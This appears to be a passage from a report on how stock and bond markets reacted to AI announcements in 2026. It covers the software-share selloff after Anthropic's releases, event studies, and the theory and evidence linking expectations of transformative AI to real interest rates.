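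The sharpest falls came on Tuesday, February 3, two trading days after the plugins' release. Zahn (2026) reported the losses for ABC News in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model it promoted for financial research, and investors sold shares in financial data companies, as Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*.

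Claude Code Security, which searches source code for weaknesses and proposes repairs for a person to approve, came out on February 20. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the falls in cybersecurity shares that followed. On February 23, Anthropic published a blog post on modernising software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. Anthropic wrote that teams using AI could do this in "quarters instead of years" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*).

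The next day Anthropic announced partnerships with several of the companies whose shares had fallen. Its new plugins would connect to products such as DocuSign and Salesforce's Slack instead of bypassing them. *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026) reported gains of 0.4 to 5.3 percent for these partners. For the position later in the year, the table below uses *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article published in Arabic in late November.

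| Announcement (2026) | Largest falls | Later | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 12: Claude Cowork | Intuit −16%, Adobe and Salesforce more than −11%, over the week | By late November, Intuit down 58% for the year, Adobe and Salesforce more than 30% | Asianet Newsable; Herbert |
| January 30: Cowork plugins | On February 3, Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom more than −15%, RELX and FactSet at least −10% | Most regained part of the loss on February 4 | Zahn |
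| February 5: Claude Opus 4.6 | FactSet −10% | FactSet gained on February 24 as a partner | Nolan; Cherian and colleagues |
| February 20: Claude Code Security | JFrog nearly −25% that day; CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler about −11% on February 23 | By late November, CrowdStrike up 72% for the year | CSIS; Herbert |
| February 23: COBOL post | IBM −13.2% | IBM +3.5% on February 24 | Thomas; Cherian and colleagues |

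These are raw returns, but the market's overall movement can't account for the largest of them. The S&P 500 fell 0.8 percent on February 3, according to InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* (2026). A share with a β of 1.5 should have lost 1.2 percent that day, but Thomson Reuters, which earns much of its revenue from legal information, lost more than 15 percent.

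### An event study of the COBOL news

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied a formal event study to several of Anthropic's announcements about old software. He sorted 31 listed firms into three groups. Eight were vendors that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems, such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant. Sixteen were financial companies that probably still use such systems, including JPMorgan and American Express. The other seven were a control group of software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Intuit. Gong used their average return as the benchmark instead of a broad market index.

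| Event date | Event window | Vendors' mean CAR | Financial users' mean CAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 27: Anthropic webinar for service companies | (−1,+1) | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| February 24: COBOL news | (−1,+1) | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| February 24: COBOL news | (0,+1) | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| February 24: COBOL news | (−3,+3) | −7.6% | −4.8% |
| March 5: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | (−1,+1) | 0.0% | −3.1% |

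Gong's main result is that the vendors lost 6.4 percent, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. He also tested whether they fell because they were vendors or because they were more exposed to old technology. He counted terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" in each firm's regulatory filings, gave the more specific terms a higher weight, and included the score in a regression. The score made no clear difference. Being a vendor was associated with a further loss of 2.6 percentage points, just short of significance at the 5 percent level. Investors therefore seem to have cared more about how a firm earned its money than about how often its filings mentioned old systems.

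But Gong centred the event on February 24, a day too late. Anthropic published its post on February 23, and IBM fell 13.2 percent the same day. When the window leaves out February 23, the vendors' loss shrinks from 6.4 to 0.9 percent, so about 5.5 percentage points must have come on February 23. IBM can't account for all of this, because even if its entire fall was abnormal, the other seven vendors must have lost more than 4 percent on average relative to the benchmark. Gong also says he focused on February 24 partly because it showed the clearest difference between the groups, which makes the significance tests less meaningful.

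The benchmark is a bigger problem, because AI announcements were moving the control firms too. On February 23 the S&P 500 software and services index touched its lowest level in ten months. If the control firms also fell, the study understates how far the vendors fell. The next day the partnership news lifted Intuit by 2.8 percent, and other software shares rose too. The vendors' small loss from February 24 onward may therefore come from a rise in the benchmark. IBM's own shares gained 3.5 percent on February 24.

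Shares in financial companies that use the old systems also fell, which does not fit the proposed mechanism. A bank that can replace its old systems more cheaply should benefit, and Gong expected users to react differently from vendors. Relative to the benchmark, the users lost about 2.9 percent on February 23 and regained only 0.3 percentage points over the next two days. Cherian and colleagues reported that investors were also discussing a Citrini Research scenario on February 23, in which AI layoffs push unemployment to 10.2 percent in 2028. That would hurt banks and card companies whatever happened to their software. Gong attributes the users' 3.1 percent loss around March 5 to the cost of reorganising their work, but shares in the sixteen financial firms tend to move together, and any unrelated shift from bank shares into software shares would produce the same result.

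Gong presents the study as exploratory. It supports the view that investors expected Anthropic's tools to take business from consultants and maintenance firms. It gives much less support to a precise estimate, and none to the idea that investors had worked out who would benefit.

### The fall before the plugins

Investors who sold software shares in February may have correctly judged that these companies would earn less, or they may have overreacted to products that did little new. Software shares were already falling before the plugins came out.

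The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a fund that tracks software shares, lost 15 percent in January, its worst month since 2008. On the last Thursday of the month, the day before the plugins, it fell 5.4 percent and stood about 22 percent below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. Investors had been betting against the sector for months. Traders who expect a price to fall borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, found that the proportion of North American software shares out on loan had been rising since September 2025.

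The widely quoted losses therefore include falls that the plugins can't have caused. Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters that by February 5 the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for seven sessions in a row and lost about $1 trillion in value since January 28. The first two of those sessions ended before the plugins came out. Similarly, Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reported a 14 percent loss for the software fund over six sessions, following its 15 percent loss in January. Four of the six sessions were in January, so adding the two figures counts part of the fall twice.

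A real change in how people used AI lay behind the earlier decline. Borri and colleagues, in their work on agents, report that agents accounted for 8.5 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in September 2025, 29.5 percent in January 2026 and 50.6 percent in March. Agentic use more than doubled between January and February alone. OpenRouter's customers are unusually technical, but investors had good reason to think that agents were about to matter for business software.

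This history makes the reaction to the plugins harder to justify. If investors already expected agents to take software companies' business, a product that confirmed this should have moved prices only a little, as in the earlier example of a launch that investors thought 80 percent likely. A loss of more than 15 percent in one day suggests that they learned something unexpected or panicked.

### What was new in the announcements

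Most of the capabilities were already public. Cowork had been available for more than two weeks when the plugins came out, and Anthropic had billed them as a relatively minor update, according to Nolan. Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark already did much the same work as Claude Code Security. As for COBOL, Gong's references include an Anthropic webinar from August 21, 2025, six months before IBM's fall, on modernising banks' old systems with Claude Code.

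An announcement can contain news even if the capability behind it is old, because it may reveal the developer's plans. Before the plugins, Thomson Reuters could hope that Anthropic would only sell it a model to use in Thomson Reuters' legal products. A legal plugin made it more likely that Anthropic would sell directly to lawyers. Thomas reports that investors saw the plugins as an attempt by Anthropic to start supplying applications. An AI developer's decision to enter its market can matter more to a company like Thomson Reuters than another improvement in the model.

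This argument works reasonably well for the plugins and less well for IBM. The COBOL post announced no new product and no entry into a new market. It may have persuaded investors that customers were using the tool, or many investors may never have thought about how much IBM earns from old software. The fall was also part of a longer decline. According to Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, IBM's shares were down 27 percent for February after the post. They fell 13.2 percent that day, so they must already have lost about 16 percent earlier in the month. Of all the episodes, IBM's one-day fall looks most like a reaction to old information that had suddenly become prominent.

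The partnerships of February 24 help test whether investors cared about Anthropic's intentions. They did not change what Claude could do, but they suggested that Anthropic wanted to work with existing software companies. Partners' shares rose, as one would expect if investors had feared direct competition. Intapp, which sells software to law firms and other professional firms, gained 7.1 percent. However, IBM's shares also rose, although Cherian and colleagues do not list it among the partners, so part of the rebound may have been a general recovery from Monday's steep losses.

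The rebound was also small. The software index rose 1.4 percent, and IBM regained less than a quarter of what it had lost the day before. Software shares then fell further, and Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'* (2026) reported that the software fund closed on April 9 at its lowest level since November 2023. The decline lasted for months, while a brief panic should have worn off within days or weeks.

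### Which firms investors sold

If investors were repricing displacement risk correctly, the firms that the new products could replace should have lost the most. The falls after the plugins roughly fit this pattern, since selling began with companies that provide legal and financial information and then spread across the sector. Green, Li and Papanikolaou found that firms with digitally deliverable products did worse around the launch, which also fits.

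Security shares are a more difficult case. On the day Claude Code Security came out, CrowdStrike fell nearly 8 percent and Okta, which manages employees' logins, fell more than 9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). Yet the tool examines code before anyone runs it, whereas CrowdStrike's main products look for intruders on computers already in use. Companies need that protection however carefully they check their code. Barclays said it saw no competition between the tool and any of the companies it covered.

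CSIS argues on these grounds that investors overreacted because they mistook one kind of security for the whole industry. It names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the companies whose core business the tool could seriously harm. All four were private, so investors who wanted to bet against code scanning had to sell something else. JFrog, whose products help companies manage and check their software components, was one of the closest listed substitutes and lost nearly a quarter of its value. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* calls JFrog's fall the clearest signal and describes the wider reaction as both accurate and overreaching.

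CrowdStrike fell even further the following Monday, by about 11 percent, although Anthropic had released nothing more on security. By then the Citrini scenario for 2028 was circulating. It contained no new facts about what AI can do today, so if it moved the price of security software, that suggests the fall reflected sentiment. The scenario may have made investors think through consequences they had neglected. That could justify selling a payroll company, but not a company whose customers will need more protection as AI makes attacks easier.

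Selling a whole sector can nonetheless make sense for investors who don't know which companies will suffer. Suppose AI will halve the value of five software firms out of ten, but nobody knows which five. Each firm's expected value drops by a quarter, so all ten share prices should fall 25 percent. As investors learn which firms are affected, five regain their whole loss and the other five fall by another third. Each price was correct given what investors knew at the time, even though half of the initial declines would look like overreactions in hindsight.

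Investors described their problem in similar terms. Axios reported that they were leaving the sector entirely because they could not tell who would survive. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, whom Zahn quotes, had written in October 2025 that identifying long-term winners and losers was "close to pure guesswork". Later returns also diverged, as one would expect from the example. By late November, CrowdStrike was up 72 percent for the year and Palo Alto Networks 89 percent, while Intuit was down 58 percent, even though it too had become an Anthropic partner.

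Uncertainty is a weaker justification for the fall in security shares, because investors could have read in February what the new tool did. But CrowdStrike's gain by November doesn't prove that its February price was wrong. In the meantime, the spread of AI-assisted attacks and concern about models such as Claude Mythos raised demand for its products, and few investors could have predicted by how much.

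### The recovery of software shares

The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26 percent from late January to its April low. By October 6 it had recovered to its highest level since November 2025, Jose (2026) reported for Reuters in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Several analysts told Jose that fears of AI disruption had been overdone.

Good earnings can't easily explain the size of the recovery. At the end of March, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 13.8 percent in 2026. By October they expected 20.6 percent, which raised the forecast for the year's earnings by about 6 percent. But the index must have risen at least 35 percent from its low to get back above its late-January level. Most of the recovery therefore came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected 2026 earnings. Some of that may have been a general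 rise in share prices, since these figures are not adjusted for the market. But much of it seems to have come from investors changing their expectations for the years after 2026.

A small change of mind about the distant future is enough to produce such a swing. The standard formula for a share whose payments grow at a constant rate is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payment, r is the annual return investors require and g is the growth rate. With r = 9 percent and g = 5 percent, the share is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their estimate of g to 3.6 percent, it is worth 18.5 times that payment, a fall of 26 percent. Nobody in February 2026 could have said with confidence which growth rate was right. This also explains how software shares could collapse while, as Chessum noted, most of the companies were reporting higher revenue and earnings that met or beat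 forecasts. A good quarter tells investors very little about growth in the 2030s.

On the evidence so far, the fear that AI would quickly ruin software companies as a group was exaggerated. Their earnings prospects improved in the same months that the use of AI agents surged. The selling of security companies was probably a mistake even given what investors knew in February, and IBM's one-day fall is hard to connect to anything new. The shares of companies such as Intuit, Adobe and Salesforce have stayed down, so investors may have identified a real threat to them.

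Herbert reports that investors have since been reassured by software companies' large customer bases and private data, which AI developers can't easily copy. But those advantages may not last. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres might make AI coding a greater threat to traditional software firms.

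## Why expectations of transformative AI should show in interest rates

The share-price falls of 2025 and 2026 were mainly about which companies would profit from AI. Transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, would matter to everyone who saves or borrows. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high if investors expected such AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

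The same three researchers developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a November 2023 paper that considers two extreme cases. In the first, AI does what people want and the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year. People who expect this have little reason to save now, because they expect to be far richer in twenty years. In the second, AI that does not share human values causes extinction, and people who expect that have no reason to save for a time when they will be dead. Either expectation leads people to save less and try to borrow more, which raises interest rates.

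### The formula

A household deciding whether to lend a little more for a year values extra consumption less the more it already consumes. Economists often write the value of extra consumption as C^−γ, where C is consumption and γ is risk aversion. With γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was.

Lending one unit therefore costs the household C₀^−γ today. Next year it gets back e^r units, where r is the real interest rate, but it discounts them for impatience, ρ, and for δ, the yearly chance of an event after which assets are worthless. Extinction is the obvious example. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extreme abundance could have the same effect, because nobody would need the money. The household adjusts its lending until the cost equals the benefit:

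C₀^−γ = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[C₁^−γ]

Here E is the average over possible futures. If consumption growth follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ, that average equals C₀^−γ × e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Solving for r gives

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ

In this formula, σ measures uncertainty about economic growth, not the daily variation in a share's returns. Chow and colleagues use different symbols and count extinction risk as part of impatience, but their equation is the same. The uncertainty term is negative because an extra dollar is worth most to a household in futures where it is poor, so greater uncertainty gives it a reason to save.

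With γ = 2 and ρ = 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Expectation | g | σ | δ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 2% | 0% | 2.9% |
| One extra point of growth | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Ordinary growth, 1% yearly chance of extinction | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3.9% |
| One extra point of growth, but much less certain | 2% | 10% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2% | 0% | 60.9% |

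Chow and colleagues use γ = 1 in their benchmark and get a real rate of 31 percent for explosive growth, which they call unprecedented.

An extra half a percentage point of growth and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction each raise the real interest rate by one percentage point. Even if real rates rose sharply, nobody could tell from the rates alone whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction.

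Fear of a catastrophe that people would survive has the opposite effect. If AI caused a war or an economic collapse, government bonds might keep paying while shares lost most of their value. Investors who feared this would want more bonds, which would push interest rates down.

### Why bonds and not shares

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so yields fall when prices rise. Government bonds make fixed payments, so their yields reflect the saving decision in the formula without the profit forecasts that complicate share prices. TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, provide the cleanest measure because their yields are already real interest rates.

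Chow and colleagues give several reasons why transformative AI would make those profits especially hard to forecast. Even if the company that builds it is listed, a government might seize the company, or the company might have promised to give away its profits above some limit, as OpenAI had when they wrote their paper. And if AI causes extinction, the shares will be worth nothing, so the prospect of large profits raises their price while the risk of extinction lowers it.

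Even good news about growth can lower share prices. In the formula used earlier for software shares, P = D / (r − g), assume that profits grow as fast as the economy. If expected growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and γ is 2, the return that investors require might rise from 7 to 9 percent, and the share price would fall from 20 times next year's payment to about 17 times. If γ is 0.5, the required return would rise only to 7.5 percent, and the price would climb to about 22 times. (The paper reverses this relationship between γ and share prices in one sentence, but its example is correct.) Whether shares should rise or fall therefore depends on γ, whose value economists still dispute, while higher expected growth raises the real interest rate for any positive γ.

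### The argument from low rates

In January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they argued, people who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that real rates would rise.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses low interest rates as evidence against near-term AGI. It cites real rates of 1.2 percent for one year and 1.6 percent for 30 years in May 2023, and calls the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. But the one-year rate is irrelevant to that question because it depends on central bank policy and what people expect over the coming year. It should stay low even if everyone is certain that growth will explode in 2040.

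The 30-year rate is better evidence, but it can only rule out fairly confident expectations. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that a 30-year bond will be worthless before it pays. Its price should then fall by 10 percent, which over 30 years adds only 0.35 percentage points a year to its yield. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points. If the actual yield is 1.6 percent, a 10 percent chance of extinction implies that the yield would have been about 1.25 percent without that risk, which is unremarkable. A 50 percent chance implies a yield of −0.7 percent without the risk, which is much harder to believe. The rates of 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI more likely than not by 2053, though they may still have given it some chance.

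### Do growth expectations raise real rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link with about thirty years of surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. The surveys cover 89 countries. For the countries with inflation-linked bonds, the researchers took real rates from those bonds. For the wider group, they subtracted expected inflation from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They also adjusted both measures for the risk that a government would default. The table gives the change in the real rate associated with one extra point of expected GDP growth:

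| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

All eight estimates are positive and statistically distinguishable from zero. By contrast, Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies using shorter-term rates or other inflation measures had found a weak or even negative relationship.

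But the response is much smaller than the two points that γ = 2 implies. Including similar regressions for consumption, real rates rise by an average of 0.53 points for each point of expected growth. Growth expectations also explain at most 10 percent of the variation in real rates. If the 0.53 held for very large changes, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would still raise real rates by about 15 points, which would be easy to detect. That is a long extrapolation, since the researchers left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys.

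They also compare real rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and find that higher rates came before faster growth. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the US data run from 1999 to 2022 and so contain only four 20-year periods, which almost entirely overlap.

There is no such test for extinction, so Chow and colleagues look at people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But people who expect only their own early death can still save for their children. Expecting extinction removes that reason too, so its effect per person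 could be larger if people believe in it as firmly as they believe a genetic test.

### The rise in real yields

Real yields are no longer low. The ten-year US real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. By early December 2026, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95 percent (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) describes the 30-year TIPS yield in late September, also about 2.95 percent, as close to a level not seen in 25 years.

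If the whole rise in the ten-year rate came from growth expectations, γ = 2 would imply about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The average response in the cross-country data would imply 2.5 points, which would be a historic boom but still far from 30 percent growth. If investors were confident that growth would take off in the 2040s, 30-year yields should be well above ten-year yields, but the two are about the same.

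Much of the rise in long-term interest rates is recent. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on March 31, covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing in interest rates. The yield on ordinary 30-year US government bonds rose from 4.63 percent on February 27, its low for the year, to 5.66 percent on October 5, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

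A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that yields may be rising because investors expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). The Dutch bank ING attributes about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and more to inflation and government deficits (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). A fifth of the rise from February to October is 0.2 percentage points. With γ = 2, that means investors expect growth to be 0.1 percentage points faster, an increase more typical of a useful technology than a transformative one.

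AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting transformative AI. Companies building data centres need money now and compete with other borrowers for it. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) says this investment pushes rates up, although weaker housing investment has offset the effect for now. A rise in rates caused by this borrowing is weak evidence of what savers expect in 2050.

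Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government debt, rather than AI investment, is holding up long-term yields. In early November 2026, AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. If AI investment had been holding yields up, they should have fallen too. This is reasonable evidence against the view that borrowing for AI raises yields, though it covers only one week. It is weaker evidence about growth expectations, since a delay in building data centres need not change how much growth investors expect in the 2040s.

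Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They add up its changes in three-day windows around different kinds of news. Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and AI releases account for none of it, since the natural rate fell around them. This method would miss any changes in investors' views about AI between releases, but Christensen and Rudebusch still call the rise a puzzle.

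Central bankers disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will invest more and households will save less. Fed chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. Both could be right for a while, because Warsh is talking about how much inflation the Fed has to fight, and Barr about the rate that balances saving and investment once inflation is under control.

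### Betting on the end of the world

The argument from low interest rates assumes that investors who expect transformative AI will trade on that belief. Investors who expect it to cause extinction have little reason to. For example, if an investor bets against bonds that mature in 2050 because they are sure the world will end in 2045, and they are right, no one will be alive to collect the winnings.

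*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the 2023 essay, extends this objection to good outcomes. A bet on early AI ties up money until the investor is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. It makes more sense for the investor to spend more now, but one person's extra spending is far too small to move interest rates. By contrast, a few well-funded traders can profit from correcting a mispriced share. A reader's comment posted with *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, adds that no one will pay an analyst to work out whether the chance of doom is 1 percent or 10 percent.

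An investor can profit earlier, however, if other people change their minds. A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment after 30 years would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation if its yield rose from 1.6 percent in May 2023 to 2.95 percent in September 2026. (The two yields come from different data series, so this is rough.) Anyone who had followed the essay's advice and bet on rising real rates would have made money without extinction or explosive growth occurring, though the rise in rates may have been unrelated to AI.

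The difficulty in betting that AI will raise real interest rates is keeping the position open until other investors agree. Real rates fell for most of the two decades before 2020. An investor who began betting against bonds in 2000 because of AI would have lost money for years and had to provide more collateral as the losses grew. A fund manager with that record would probably have lost their clients before other investors came to agree.

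Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary households need not foresee transformative AI as long as financial markets do. This reply holds if enough money belongs to people who take transformative AI seriously. If only a small minority do, pension funds will buy the bonds they sell at nearly the same price. The essay's logic survives, because it already allowed that markets could be wrong, but low rates become a poorer guide to when AI will arrive. The objection is strongest for extinction, because a growth boom would unfold over years in which money still mattered, giving investors time and reason to trade on it.

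### When faster growth would not raise rates

The g in the formula is the expected consumption growth of the people who buy bonds, and they may not be the people who gain from AI. Suppose total consumption grows by 11 percent a year, but bond buyers expect AI to take over their work and their own consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1 percent, and ignoring uncertainty, r is −1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

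The owners of AI, who will be much richer, would probably borrow from these households until the rate rose again. Low rates can last only if something stops the owners from borrowing, such as credit limits or the riskiness of their own wealth. Chow and colleagues discuss models in which households can't insure against losing income, and in the simplest of these, growth raises rates just as much as before. But that result requires each household's income risk to be unrelated to economic growth, which would not be true if AI raised growth by replacing workers.

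Uncertainty can reverse the effect even if everyone's consumption rises or falls together. If next year's consumption is equally likely to be 30 percent higher or 20 percent lower, it rises by 5 percent on average. With γ = 2, however, an extra dollar next year is worth 0.59 times as much as today in the good case and 1.56 times as much in the bad case. The average is 1.08, so people want to save more and the real rate becomes negative.

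The effect on interest rates also depends on what the growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them and an extra dollar would lose its value. If it produced a treatment that added thirty healthy years to a person's life, people might save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They accept that the link could also break if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', since growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

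Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether good news about AI should raise or lower bond yields. The simplest version of the formula implies that they should rise, but they fell around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Björkegren, however, found that yields rose around open-weight releases.

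## What bond yields did around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields on US government bonds fell around AI model releases and stayed lower for weeks. They first posted their study in July 2025, under the title *Pricing Transformative AI*. Their working paper later that year covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and has the same main finding.

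### The releases and the bonds

The 30 dates are when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major updates to their flagship models. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four developers from the rankings of Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. Each developer had a model in the top ten in more than 60 percent of the rankings checked, compared with 36 percent for Meta, the next highest.

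Even a model's release date can be debatable. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to May 15, 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.0 to January 30, 2025. Björkegren, who uses the developers' announcement dates where he can, dates both releases about seven weeks earlier.

For each release date, Andrews and Farboodi look at Federal Reserve estimates of the yields on zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity. The maturities range from one to 30 years for ordinary Treasury bonds and from two to 20 years for inflation-protected ones (TIPS). Starting from 30 trading days before a release, average Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by about 1 percent and that of a 30-year one by about 3 percent.

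To deal with the overlapping event windows, Andrews and Farboodi borrow a regression from Björkegren's work:

Δy = Σ αⱼ + ε

Δy is the change in a yield on one trading day. The sum has one term for every release whose window includes that day, and j is the number of trading days since that release (negative if the release is still to come). Take November 17, 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 three trading days earlier, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. With windows of 15 trading days on either side, the equation for November 17 is

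Δy = α₃ + α₀ + α₋₁ + ε

The regression finds the values of α that best fit all the days together. Adding them up across the window gives the total change in the yield around a typical release.

With windows of 30 trading days on either side of each release, every trading day of 2025 falls inside at least one window, leaving none that year for comparison. The analysis therefore depends on whether yields moved differently around the real release dates than around other possible dates.

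### Testing against chance

Andrews and Farboodi test this in two ways. In the permutation test, they draw random trading days, matching the number in each calendar year of the real list (one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025). They rerun the regression on these placebo dates and repeat the whole process 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect on yields. To calculate it, they double the share of placebo results that are more extreme than the real one in the same direction, because an unusual rise would have counted as well as an unusual fall.

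This test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, but they may not be, since a developer may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the clusters of releases but matches them with the wrong days in the bond market. The test assumes instead that daily yield changes behave the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 days of data after the last release, which excludes the eight dates after July 7, 2025 and leaves only 22.

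Looking at many bonds creates another problem. The main results cover seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities, and one of twelve yields could easily show an unusual fall by luck. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi take the largest fall among all the bonds and compare it with the largest fall among all the bonds in each placebo draw. (They do the same for rises.) The corrected p-values are:

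| | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time shift, ±15 days | Time shift, ±30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence across all 30 releases is decent but not overwhelming. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and the correction doesn't account for having tried two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that readers who want one p-value for each method can double the smaller one, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The smaller p-values come from the shorter window, but that was already the main window in the 2025 version, so they did not pick it to suit the new data.

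Yields follow their normal path until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then begin to fall. Björkegren's estimates for closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, have the same pattern. By the day before a release, 30-year yields had fallen by 12.2 basis points, out of a total fall of 17.6 by the end of the window. If the models caused the fall, bond investors must have learned most of what mattered before the public could use the models. Early testers and rumours make that possible, but leaks seem unlikely to have given investors that much information.

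### Good and bad news about AI progress

The table's "faster" and "slower" labels are based on a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi compare the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases ("faster") and later around 13 ("slower").

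The fall in yields comes almost entirely from the 17 faster releases. Around the slower ones, yields fell little or not at all, and the change was not statistically significant at any maturity. This makes coincidence less likely, since there is no obvious reason why unrelated bond-market news would track forecasters' views of AI progress.

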